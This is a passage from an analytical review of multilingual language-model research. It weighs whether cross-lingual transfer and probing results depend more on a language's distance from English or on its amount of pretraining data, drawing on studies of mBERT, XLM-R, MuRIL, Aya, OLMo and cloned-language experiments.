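Some results fit neither explanation. XLM-R was pretrained on much more Chinese text than mBERT, yet its parsing drop for Chinese was 85.4 points, almost twice mBERT's. The tokenizer may be responsible, since Chinese has no spaces between words and the two models split text differently. In question answering, the drop for Thai was 43.2 points in mBERT and 14.8 in XLM-R. More pretraining text could explain the smaller drop, as could other differences between the models, but grammar could not because Thai grammar is the same for both.

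Lauscher and colleagues also gave the English-trained systems a few labelled examples in the target language. For some languages, ten sentences improved parsing by up to 40 points, and the gains were largest for distant languages with little pretraining text. If the model stayed frozen here too, its activations must already have contained much of the grammatical structure that the English parser had missed. Much of the drop would then be transfer loss, even for languages with little pretraining text.

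### Word senses in 28 languages

Goworek and Dubossarsky argue that word meaning follows the same pattern as inference. Their models classify whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "date" can mean an evening out or a day on the calendar. Accuracy correlated strongly with the log of the amount of pretraining data in a language on all but one of their datasets. The correlations with syntactic similarity were weaker and less consistent.

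The paper shows these correlations only in charts, but they can be checked against the scores in its appendix. For XLM-R fine-tuned on English, the correlation between log size and accuracy is 0.74 across the 14 languages of the AM²iCo dataset (95% interval 0.35 to 0.91). On the XL dataset, which is the exception, it is 0.16 across 12 languages.

Goworek and Dubossarsky could not explain the exception, but the choice of languages may be one reason. The largest pretraining corpus in AM²iCo is about 90 times the size of the smallest. In XL, the corpora for all the languages except Estonian are within a factor of about five of each other in size, which leaves little variation in size that could explain differences in performance. The XL tests also differ in difficulty, with human accuracy ranging from 74% in German to 97% in Farsi.

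The evidence comparing the two causes is weaker than the evidence for size alone. Goworek and Dubossarsky never put size and similarity into one regression. They argue that the high correlation between size and similarity further undermines the contribution of similarity, but it makes the contribution of size equally uncertain. Measurement error may also make size look more important, because the developers of these models published their corpus sizes, whereas URIEL's distances are noisy. Goworek and Dubossarsky call the correlations inconclusive, which is why they added the test with MuRIL.

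For a few languages, their results also allow a rough estimate of transfer loss. On German, a model fine-tuned on 8,750 German examples scored 74.1 and one fine-tuned on 8,750 English examples scored 69.3, a loss of 4.8 points. On one French test, however, the English model scored 10.4 points higher than the French one (84.1 against 73.7), which makes the loss negative. Goworek and Dubossarsky suspect that the English training examples are better, which would make the French model a poor baseline.

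### The same question in 266 languages

Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared transfer in tagging, parsing and topic classification. For tagging and parsing, they took existing systems from the UDPipe 2 toolkit, trained on 70 languages, and applied them to 153 languages. These systems combine mBERT features with word and character features learned from each training language. For topic classification, they trained small neural networks on each of 194 languages and tested every network on all 194. The networks' inputs were either counts of short letter sequences or the activations of a frozen mBERT.

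The best predictor depended on both the task and the input:

| Task | Input | Best predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | mBERT and monolingual features | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 |
| Tagging | mBERT and monolingual features | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 |
| Topics | Letter sequences | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.65 |
| Topics | Letter sequences, all in Latin script | Similarity of basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
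| Topics | Frozen mBERT | Shared characters | 0.27 |

*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites this study as large-scale confirmation that linguistic distance predicts transfer. The study does confirm this for parsing. However, none of the similarity measures predicted results well for the topic classifier on frozen mBERT activations, which is the closest of these systems to a probe for meaning.

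Blaschke and colleagues computed correlations within each test language and then averaged them across languages. This keeps differences in test difficulty from distorting the result but, as with LangRank, hides most of the effect of the target language's own pretraining text. Their "training set size" counts labelled sentences and had almost no effect.

A separate comparison of the topic classifiers does show an effect of pretraining. The table gives their average accuracy for languages included in mBERT's pretraining text and for those left out.

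| | Target included | Target not included |
|---|---|---|
| Source included | 68.3% | 36.1% |
| Source not included | 46.5% | 33.2% |

Including the target language in mBERT's pretraining raises accuracy by 32 points if the source language was also included, but by only 13 if it was not. The first case applies to English probes, because English is always included. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the languages missing from mBERT's pretraining also tend to be unlike the included ones, and some use characters that its tokenizer does not recognise. Weak encoding by mBERT probably also explains part of the gap. Even when Blaschke and colleagues trained and tested on the same language, classifiers using mBERT averaged 58.2%, compared with 66.7% for those using letter sequences.

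They also tested both pretraining and linguistic similarity in one mixed-effects regression, with a term for shared script and random effects for source and target languages. Most of the variables were significant predictors in each experiment. But the regression records only whether the target language was in the pretraining data, not how much text it had, so German and Basque get the same value. It can therefore show that both causes predict transfer, but not how the effect of doubling the text compares with the effect of a given difference in grammar.

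Parsing and topic classification have different best predictors, even though both use mBERT without fine-tuning it here. The different training methods in Lauscher and colleagues' study are therefore less likely to explain the whole contrast. However, the parsing systems also used monolingual features, which may transfer poorly to distant languages.

### Both causes in recent language models

Newer models usually answer questions without fine-tuning on the task. *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* tested six such models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Guo and Sasano presented the paper at a Japanese conference in March 2026, without peer review. They chose 37 languages that each make up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Their predictors were each language's distances from English in URIEL+ and the log of its number of Common Crawl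 pages.

The models did three tasks: reading comprehension, exam questions, and translating English sentences into a language and back. For each model and task, Guo and Sasano also searched for the weighted combination of syntactic distance and resources that correlated best with the scores. The combination generally correlated at least as strongly as either predictor alone, so they conclude that the two are complementary. That result alone is weak evidence, because they chose the weights on the same data, and a search that can set either weight to zero cannot do worse than the better predictor.

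The published figures allow a stronger test. For two predictors, the highest correlation R that any weighting can reach satisfies

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation of the scores with closeness to English, r₂ their correlation with resources, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two predictors. For reading comprehension in one Qwen model, r₁ = 0.45, r₂ = 0.46 and R = 0.60, which gives r₁₂ ≈ 0.15. The other five models give 0.14 to 0.16. In this sample, then, closeness and resources hardly go together, so a regression can separate them. The table shows the standardised coefficients that follow, averaged over the six models. They do not appear in the paper.

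| Task | Closeness alone (r₁) | Resources alone (r₂) | Correlation between the two (r₁₂) | Coefficient of closeness | Coefficient of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Exam questions | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Round-trip translation | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

With 37 languages, the standard errors for reading comprehension and translation are about 0.12, so resources and closeness to English are both clearly associated with the scores. Closeness has about as large a coefficient as resources for reading comprehension and exam questions, which both test meaning, so the results do not fit a simple division in which distance matters only for grammar. For translation, which also depends on grammar, closeness has the larger coefficient. Results vary a good deal between models. In Gemma 3, closeness correlates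 with scores more strongly than resources do on all three tasks.

The low correlation between the predictors partly reflects the choice of languages. Guo and Sasano excluded languages below 0.1% of Common Crawl, which removed most of those that both have little data and are distant from English. This exclusion makes the two causes easier to separate, but it also narrows the range of resources and may understate their effect. The number of web pages is a noisy proxy for the models' pretraining text, which would also make some of the effect of resources appear as an effect of closeness to English. The scores measure how well a model performs in a language, so they cannot show whether an English-trained probe would find the relevant information there.

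### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

A variable can predict transfer without causing it. Lauscher and colleagues found that similarity in phonology, the sound systems of languages, was the best predictor of XLM-R's transfer on four of the five tasks. XLM-R processes only written text, so it is hard to see how the sounds themselves could affect a parser. Phonological similarity is more likely a proxy for something else that related or neighbouring languages share, such as vocabulary, grammar or plentiful text.

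The same problem affects claims that one kind of predictor is enough. In *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 source languages for tagging in about twenty target languages, using XLM-R, mBERT and an older type of network without multilingual pretraining. They trained every model on the same number of source-language sentences. They conclude that typological features and dataset features can each give good rankings, but that combining them works best.

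| Predictors for XLM-R, besides family and geographic distance | Ranking score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Summary distances in grammar and sound | 0.574 |
| Individual features of grammar and sound | 0.707 |
| Summary distances and dataset features | 0.826 |
| Individual features and dataset features | 0.827 |

Their experiments do not quite test the first part of that conclusion. Every ranking used family-tree distance and geographic distance, and those that used dataset features also used typological ones. Family-tree distance was also by far the most important predictor for XLM-R and mBERT. The dataset features were word overlap and measures of vocabulary variety, so the study contains no measure of pretraining text.

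Even a clean result of this kind would not identify the cause. If scarcity and distance are strongly correlated, either one predicts transfer almost as well as both together, whichever is responsible. Feature importance scores from decision trees do not solve this problem. In LangRank, the ratio of dataset sizes ranked among the most important features for translation because the trees used it often, but it scored only 3.7 out of 100 by itself.

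A predictor can also omit information about the model. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) proposes that fixed properties of languages cannot adequately describe how a particular model relates them. A language that seems an ideal source based on these properties may be useless if the model cannot encode its script.

### English in the ATLAS matrix

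*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) examines whether English is a good source language because of its grammar or its data. It uses transfer scores for 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages from ATLAS, a project that trained hundreds of models to measure how much pretraining on one language helps another. The scores measure transfer during pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

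A random forest, a large set of decision trees, predicted the scores from 387 typological features. When each language was held out in turn, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.705. A forest that used script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, and the difference was not significant. With stricter tuning, the typological forest reached only 0.58.

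Typological similarity alone correlated with transfer at just 0.037, so the forest's success cannot come simply from better transfer between similar languages. One possible explanation is that 387 features are enough to identify each of 24 languages. The forest could then learn which languages are generally good sources or easy targets, and use this to predict transfer for pairs in which only one language is new. When both languages were new, its correlation fell to about 0.41.

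English had the highest average score as a source language in the original matrix, followed by Hebrew. Harmsen and colleagues then estimated how much of each score was attributable to Wikipedia size, differences in script, and distance in language family and geography, and subtracted that part. After this adjustment, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest. The top language changed between repeated runs, but English consistently lost first place.

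The reversal suggests that much of English's rank as a source comes from plentiful data, but the adjustment also removes the effects of family distance and script differences, which are themselves forms of linguistic distance. The typological features came second, so they could only explain what the first step had left over. Any advantage of English that both its grammar and its resources could explain was therefore attributed to resources, script and relatedness. Harmsen and colleagues describe the adjustment as a diagnostic and do not claim that it identifies a cause.

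## Models and languages in which the two causes come apart

Researchers can test the same languages in models with different training mixtures, which changes the data but keeps each language's distance from English fixed. They can also compare languages that have equal shares of one model's training text but differ in their distance from English, so data share cannot explain a gap in probe performance between them.

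Two models rarely differ only in their training mixture. They usually have different tokenizers too, and changing the dominant language from English to Chinese also changes which languages are close to the dominant one.

### Predicting brain responses from an English and a Chinese model

In their study of people listening to *The Little Prince*, Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained on about 55% Chinese text. For each model and language, they fitted a linear regression to predict the listeners' brain activity from the model's activations, and tested it on a held-out part of the recording. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the scans.

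Like a probe, such a regression is linear and leaves the model frozen. But it predicts a brain scan instead of a label such as "grammatical". A high score therefore doesn't show that any particular property can be read from the activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

| Model | Main training language | English listeners | French listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
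| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | Many | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BLOOM-7B | Many | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Chinese scores highest in Baichuan2, whereas a fixed penalty for distance from English would put it last in every model. Distance therefore cannot be the only cause, at least for these scores. Each language group was scanned in a different scanner at a different institution, which could raise or lower all the scores for one language. Scanner differences could not reverse the ranking between the two models, because both models predicted the same scans.

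The paper's abstract describes English as Baichuan2's worst language, but the model's French score is lower. Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two languages as the share of grammatical features on which they differ. By this measure, Chinese is slightly closer to French (0.44) than to English (0.48). If distance from Chinese, the model's dominant language, determined the scores, French should have scored slightly higher than English. But the French and English scores differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence either way.

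The tokenizer may account for part of the reversal. LLaMA-2 splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average, and Baichuan2 splits it into 1.6. The layer that best predicts brain activity is 2.1 layers later for Chinese than for English in LLaMA-2, but 1.7 layers earlier in Baichuan2. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their finding that fertility, the number of tokens per word, explains much of the shift between layers. But fertility can't be the full explanation, because even Baichuan2 uses slightly more tokens per word for Chinese than for English (1.6 against 1.4), which should make the best layer for Chinese slightly later.

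They also report that distance still matters after accounting for training data. In the two English-dominant models, LLaMA-2 and GPT-2, the partial correlation with the scores is −0.34 for distance and −0.47 for training data. (The second figure makes sense only if the variable measures how scarce the data is.) But the two predictors correlate at 0.89, which gives a variance inflation factor of 4.8, and the study has only three languages. In the multilingual models, neither predictor clearly predicted the scores, as would be expected if distance lowered scores only when training text is scarce.

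Scores fell 2.3 times as steeply with linguistic distance in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with syntax, as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. This difference could be an effect of distance, but scores in the frontal region also vary with the training mixture. LLaMA-2 scores 0.80 for English and 0.32 for Chinese there, while Baichuan2 scores 0.41 and 0.79. The steeper decline may therefore mean that a model's handling of syntax suffers more than its handling of word meaning when it has less training data in a language.

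### Does the transfer also reverse?

All these scores come from regressions trained and tested on the same language, so they correspond to within-language accuracy. They show that the training mixture affects how well a model encodes a language, but they don't measure transfer loss.

Guo and colleagues measured transfer by fitting a regression on listeners of one language and testing it on listeners of another. In XLM-R, the English regression retained 73% of its English score in French and 52% in Chinese. Relative to the score of the target language's own regression, it retained 77% and 57%. On that second measure, every pair that includes Chinese retained 51% to 57%, while the French regression retained 66% in English.

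XLM-R suits this comparison because its training corpus had similar amounts of French and Chinese. Goworek and Dubossarsky list a little under 60 gigabytes of French and a little under 50 of simplified Chinese, plus some traditional Chinese. The regressions trained on each language also do about equally well. The weaker transfer to Chinese therefore looks more like an effect of grammar or script than of scarce data. The different scanners are a bigger problem here than in the comparison of models, because a regression fitted to scans from one institution has to predict scans from another.

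For LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, the transfer tests start from each model's dominant language:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Distance | Test language's own regression | Transferred regression | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | English | French | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 74% |
| LLaMA-2 | English | Chinese | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Baichuan2 | Chinese | French | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 76% |
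| Baichuan2 | Chinese | English | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 61% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the transferred score divided by the test language's own score. Guo and colleagues describe Baichuan2's results as a reversed gradient because transfer is now weakest to English. But the source language also changed, from English to Chinese. The distance between the two languages is the same in either direction, so the distance hypothesis also predicts poor transfer both ways, and the shares retained are almost identical. The hypothesis does not, however, predict that French would retain as much from Chinese as from English. These mixed results do not exclude either account.

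A more informative test would be to train the regression on English in Baichuan2 and apply it to French and Chinese. It should transfer better to French if linguistic distance is the main cause, and better to Chinese if the amount of training data is. Testing an English probe for a property such as grammaticality in a model trained mostly on Chinese, Japanese or Arabic would be more direct. The closest existing result is from Laurent and colleagues, who found that English sentiment steering in Qwen3 worked better in Chinese than in German, which is consistent with the data explanation.

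### A model of Indian languages

MuRIL, a model trained on English and Indian languages, did best on Hindi no matter which other language Goworek and Dubossarsky used to fine-tune it on their word-sense task.

Distance alone would predict better results on English than on Hindi, because German and French are both closer to English. Data alone would predict the same, because MuRIL's corpus has about four times as much English as Hindi. The paper's discussion says Hindi has the larger corpus, but its table of sizes shows the opposite. If Hindi's lead comes from the related Indian languages, as the paper also suggests, the result is evidence against measuring data by a language's own share, but not against the importance of data more broadly.

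The Hindi test may be easier. We can check this by comparing results on the same tests for XLM-R, a model of similar size. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. MCL and XL are the two datasets that include English.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | Hindi | English (MCL) | English (XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | MuRIL | 69.8 | 68.5 | 62.0 |
| German | XLM-R | 76.7 | 85.2 | 67.6 |
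| French | MuRIL | 64.0 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| French | XLM-R | 78.8 | 85.5 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | MuRIL | 56.6 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | XLM-R | 44.2 | 68.1 | 61.3 |

After German or French fine-tuning, switching from XLM-R to MuRIL raises Hindi's score relative to English by almost 10 points on the MCL test but lowers it by 1 to 6 points on the XL test. Hindi's lead in MuRIL is therefore weak evidence that the pretraining mixture matters. After Chinese fine-tuning, MuRIL scores near chance on English and only a little better on Hindi.

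Switching from Hindi to English training data lowered Hindi test scores about half as much in MuRIL as in XLM-R. In XLM-R, a model fine-tuned on Hindi scored 88.9 on the Hindi test and one fine-tuned on English scored 78.7, a transfer loss of 10.2 points. In MuRIL the scores were 86.5 and 81.4, a loss of 5.1 points. Linguistic distance cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both models. The absolute amount of Hindi text cannot explain it either, because MuRIL's corpus had only about a third as much as XLM-R's. Possible reasons are Hindi's larger share of MuRIL's corpus and the related languages in it. MuRIL's developers also trained it on documents paired with their translations, which could have aligned Hindi with English directly.

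The appendix contains a broader comparison that Goworek and Dubossarsky do not discuss. They also tested the English-tuned models on AM²iCo, where each item pairs an English sentence with one in another language. The test items and the linguistic distances are the same for both models:

| Test language | XLM-R | MuRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Urdu | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| German | 69.9 | 65.3 |
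| Basque, Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish (average) | 69.2 | 57.0 |
| Arabic, Chinese, Georgian, Japanese, Kazakh, Korean and Russian (average) | 67.5 | 50.2 |

In XLM-R, German does better than Urdu and Bengali. In MuRIL, which had no German in its official training mixture, Urdu and Bengali both do better than German. The paper gives no MuRIL corpus size for Bengali, but the score suggests the model was trained on it. A fixed effect of distance from English can't explain this change in order, so the comparison rules out distance as the only cause for this task more convincingly than the Hindi results do.

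The comparison is also evidence against explaining the results only by each language's own share of the training data. None of the twelve languages in the last three rows is officially in MuRIL's training data, yet the model scores 65.3 on German and at about chance level on most of the languages in the last row. Script seems to matter more than grammar here. MuRIL scores higher on Basque, Finnish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, than on Russian (51.7), which is related to English but uses Cyrillic. Its tokenizer may handle Cyrillic, Chinese and Korean characters badly, and names or loanwords in the Latin alphabet may also appear in its English training text. Some German text could also have been included in the English part of the corpus, which would explain part of the German score.

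These results come from fine-tuned models, so they are limited evidence about probes. MuRIL had no German in its pretraining mixture, but it reached 80.0 on German after fine-tuning on 54,700 German examples. Training was also unreliable. A version fine-tuned on many languages, including German, scored only 50.9 on German, so some of the other chance-level results may be failures of training rather than of transfer.

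### Entailment probes in OLMo and Aya

*Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), used probes on a multilingual model trained on almost equal amounts of Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The model, Tiny Aya Global, has 3.35 billion parameters, and its training mixture includes 1.7% Spanish, 1.6% Dutch, 1.8% Japanese and 13.8% English. The comparison model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, was trained almost entirely on English text because its developers filtered out documents in other languages.

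The probes predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs come from the English dataset SICK and its translations. The thesis fits a separate probe for each layer and language, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the three classes' F1 scores. F1 combines how many cases of a class the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. Always choosing the most common answer scores about 0.25.

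| Language | Aya: own probe | OLMo: own probe | OLMo: answers when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Dutch | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Dutch and Japanese make up equal shares of Aya's data, and their within-language probe scores at the final layer are nearly equal, even though Japanese is much further from English. Linguistic distance therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the encoding.

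OLMo's Japanese probe scores 0.82, although the model was trained on hardly any Japanese and its own Japanese answers are less accurate than always choosing the most common answer. The probe may rely on simple cues such as repeated words, which a model could encode with very little knowledge of Japanese. In the Japanese pairs, the two sentences share about 60% of their words when one entails the other and only 27% when they are unrelated. The high score therefore may not mean that scarce training data hardly affects encoding.

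### Why Japanese remains an outlier

Ramos Fernandez compared the directions of probes trained separately on each language by computing the cosine similarity between their weights. In both OLMo and Aya, similarity peaked in the middle layers, at around 0.7 to 0.8 for pairs among English, Spanish and Dutch and around 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. Data share cannot explain the gap in Aya, because its training data contains slightly more Japanese than Spanish or Dutch. Aya's larger share of Japanese data (1.8%, compared with almost none in OLMo) also seems to have brought the Japanese probes little closer to the others, though the two models differ in size and many other ways.

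The thesis concludes that Japanese differs from the other languages because it is distant from English, not because it has little data. This rules out an explanation based only on data if, and only if, the right measure is a language's own share of the training data. Spanish and Dutch can also benefit from Aya's English text and its other European languages, while Japanese has no related language with a comparable amount of text.

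The translations may also make Japanese look more different from English. The Spanish and Dutch versions began as machine translations that people then corrected, whereas translators produced the Japanese version entirely by hand. Machine translations often follow the wording of the original, which could make the Spanish and Dutch probes more like the English one. Annotators also relabelled the Japanese pairs, and 13.4% of the labels differ from the English ones. Ramos Fernandez repeated several analyses with the original labels and most results changed little, so the relabelling is probably not the main reason for the difference.

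Direct transfer gave less orderly results. In OLMo, the English probe worked well in Spanish from the middle layers onwards but much less well in Dutch, the closest of the three languages to English. Neither hypothesis predicts this. Probes trained on the other languages did badly in Japanese at every depth, while Japanese probes worked fairly well in the other languages in the middle layers. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry by itself. The thesis suggests that the English, Spanish and Dutch probes rely partly on shared spellings and related words, which Japanese lacks, while a Japanese probe has to use signals common to all four languages.

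Aya's probes transferred less well overall than OLMo's, the opposite of what we would expect if Aya's more balanced data helped. Their scores varied sharply from layer to layer and often fell below the baseline. Two more passes of training on the target language removed most of the problem. In both models, this retraining barely changed the weights. Their cosine similarity to the original weights was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees.

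An adjustment this small suggests that the probe's directions were mostly right but its thresholds were wrong. A large constant shift between two languages' activations lowers macro-F1 but not AUC, and a slight turn of the probe's weights can cancel it. Subtracting each language's average activation before applying the English probe would test this explanation without training on Spanish labels.

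After the brief retraining, the disadvantage of Japanese shrank in Aya's early and middle layers, and in some cases disappeared, but remained in the late layers. In OLMo it persisted more generally. More Japanese training text may therefore improve alignment but not complete it. Only Japanese is distant from the other three languages in the thesis, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap comes from grammar, from script or from something particular to Japanese. Adding Turkish or Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet but have very different grammar from English, would help separate the effects of grammar and script.

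## Experiments that change the amount of data and keep the language fixed

Comparing Aya with OLMo can only suggest what effect the extra Japanese text had. Researchers who train their own models can change the amount of text in one language and keep the rest of the setup the same.

### Subsampled Wikipedias

An early experiment of this kind used static word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers regardless of the sentence it appears in. Static vectors are not activations of a language model, so the results are mainly of historical interest here. Researchers had noticed that the vectors of some languages matched the English ones badly, and most blamed differences between the languages. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, suspected a shortage of text instead. Their test had three steps:

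1. Train word vectors on the full English Wikipedia and, separately, on a sample of the Spanish one.
2. Take 1,000 or 5,000 English words with known translations and find the rotation that brings their vectors closest to the Spanish ones.
3. Rotate the vectors of other English words and rank the Spanish words by closeness. A word scores 1 if its translation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

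The samples ranged from the size of the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia (1.3 million tokens) to that of the Catalan or Ukrainian one (268 million). Average scores rose with sample size, as they did with samples of the Arabic and Japanese Wikipedias. For frequent Spanish words the improvement levelled off at one to two million sentences, but for rarer words it continued up to about ten million.

They also matched English with itself, by rotating vectors from a small English sample onto vectors from the full English Wikipedia. The score reached 1.0 only with a million sentences for frequent words and five million for infrequent ones. With less text, the match was imperfect even though the linguistic distance was zero.

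Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of each of three others in turn and measured how much better Spanish matched English than that language did. In further versions, they matched the topics of the articles and reduced every word to its dictionary form, which removes most differences in morphology.

| Spanish compared with | Tokens after cutting | Gap, full Wikipedias | Gap, equal size | Gap, topics also matched | Gap, dictionary forms |
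|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 26.1 million | 0.068 | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Basque | 14.3 million | 0.291 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.129 |
| Quechua | 0.4 million | 0.506 | −0.017 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that poor matches come largely from too little text and training, not primarily from differences between languages. The Galician result supports this conclusion, but Galician is a close relative of Spanish. With only 409,000 tokens, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. The gap vanished because both languages almost failed. This shows that scarcity is enough to ruin the match for Spanish, but not that Quechua would match English as well as Spanish does if it had more text.

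Basque is the most informative case because it is unrelated to Spanish and its scores are well above zero. Cutting the Spanish corpus to the size of the Basque one closed only 14% of the gap between their scores. Using dictionary forms nearly halved the remaining gap, but mainly because the Spanish score fell from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score hardly changed (0.420 to 0.404). Most of the gap therefore remained at equal corpus size, so this result is more favorable to the distance hypothesis than the paper's conclusion is.

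### Separate language models for each language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with real language-model activations in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used the Goldfish models, each trained on one language with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. The Goldfish developers adjusted these sizes for the byte premium.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is close to 1 when sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in another. It was computed for pairs of models given translations of the same sentences, across nine languages. With 1,000 megabytes of training text per language, CKA averaged 0.78 at the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. CKA rose with every increase in training text, but the models also grew from 39 to 125 million parameters between 10 and 100 megabytes, so only the steps from 5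 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes isolate the effect of the amount of text.

Among the 1,000-megabyte models, CKA also fell as syntactic distance rose (ρ = −0.64 over 36 language pairs). Unequal amounts of text cannot explain this trend, because these models all had the same amount. The p-value, below 0.001, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 36 pairs were independent, although they come from only nine languages. Zhou and colleagues did not separate syntactic distance from correlated factors such as geographic distance and relatedness.

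They also paired English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, again with 1,000 megabytes of text each. The difference in CKA between true and random pairings was 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.59 for Chinese and 0.62 for French. The four languages are usually considered low-resource, but most of their disadvantage disappears when the amount of text is equal.

CKA ignores rotations, but an English probe depends on them. Zhou and colleagues found that an English sentence's nearest match in the other model was its translation in only 0.2% of cases without a rotation, and in 89% after they fitted one on about 4,000 translated sentences. When they inserted English activations for a country's name into models of five other languages, the probability of that country's capital rose in 66–85% of cases with the rotation and in fewer than half without it. Without a rotation, an English probe would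 presumably fail in a separately trained German model, even if the two models organised their sentences in the same way.

In a multilingual model, joint training has to bring the languages' representations into the same orientation. A language's share of the training data matters only in such a model, because a model trained on one language has no mixture of languages.

### Cloned languages

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, studied joint training on two languages with the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies but no tokens in common. To create the second language, they copied the whole vocabulary of an English tokenizer and gave each copied token a new number. They then encoded each passage of English text with either the original tokens or the copies, chosen at random.

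Most of their models had 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. The main measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts new text. They also computed the token efficiency of each language:

token efficiency = tokens a monolingual model would need for the same perplexity / tokens the model saw in that language

A value above 1 means the other language helped, and a value below 1 means it did harm.

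With half the text in each clone, the perplexity was 26.1 in both. A model trained on only one clone's half reached 25.3, so adding the other half slightly hurt performance (token efficiency 0.89). When one clone had 90% of the text and the other 10%, the rarer clone's perplexity was 32.8. A monolingual model trained on the same 120 million tokens as the rarer clone reached only 48.4, so adding the larger clone helped the rarer one as much as more than doubling its text would have.

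Measurements inside the models were consistent with this result. At the tenth of twelve layers, the cosine similarity between the activations of matching tokens was 0.46 in the balanced model and 0.90 in the 90/10 model. The similarity between the two clones' gradients, the weight changes that training on each clone's text would produce, rose from 0.07 to 0.53. Training on the larger clone therefore moved the weights in a direction that also suited the rarer one.

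Their closest experiment to probing was fine-tuning models on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, in one clone and testing them in the other. Transfer was poor in the balanced model and much better in the imbalanced ones.

Neither pure hypothesis predicts this result. The two languages have identical grammar and 600 million tokens each, so the loss should be small under either one. One possible explanation is that a balanced model gains enough from each clone to build separate mechanisms for it, whereas reusing existing mechanisms is more efficient for a clone with 10% of the text. Linguistic distance is still not zero in every sense, because the two languages share no tokens and so differ in script as much as languages can.

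The effect was stronger with more training data or a larger model. With 4.8 billion training tokens, or with about 300 million parameters, the 90/10 model beat the balanced one in both clones. In the 4.8-billion-token runs, this means that training on 480 million tokens of the rarer clone gave better results in that clone than training on 2.4 billion.

### Data share and absolute amount

It is tempting to conclude that a small share helps, but in the basic setup the rarer clone still had a higher perplexity at 10% (32.8) than at 50% (26.1). A smaller share brought better sharing between the clones and less text to learn from. To see the two effects separately, one needs runs with the same amount of text but different shares, or the same share but different surroundings. The runs of Schäfer and colleagues include both:

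| Tokens in the clone | Its share | Rest of the training text | Perplexity | Implied weight of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 100% | none | 48.4 | – |
| 120 million | 10% | nine other clones with 10% each | 35.7 | 0.07 |
| 120 million | 10% | one clone with 90% | 32.8 | 0.12 |
| 67 million | 5.6% | one clone with 50%, eight with 5.6% each | 33.4 | 0.15 |
| 600 million | 100% | none | 25.3 | – |
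| 600 million | 50% | one clone with 50% | 26.1 | −0.11 |

Three of the runs have 120 million tokens in the clone, and the run with a 100% share does worst by far. Two runs have the same amount of data and the same share, but their results differ because only one has a dominant language. The clone does better in the run with 67 million tokens than it does with 120 million tokens among ten equal clones.

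The last column, calculated from the published token efficiencies, applies the idea of effective exposure. It shows how many tokens in the clone one token of other text was worth. This weight ranges from −0.11 to 0.15. If it depended only on similarity between languages, it would be 1 in every row, because the clones are identical. The value of text in another language therefore also depends on the training mixture, which a regression with one fixed weight for each pair of languages would not account for.

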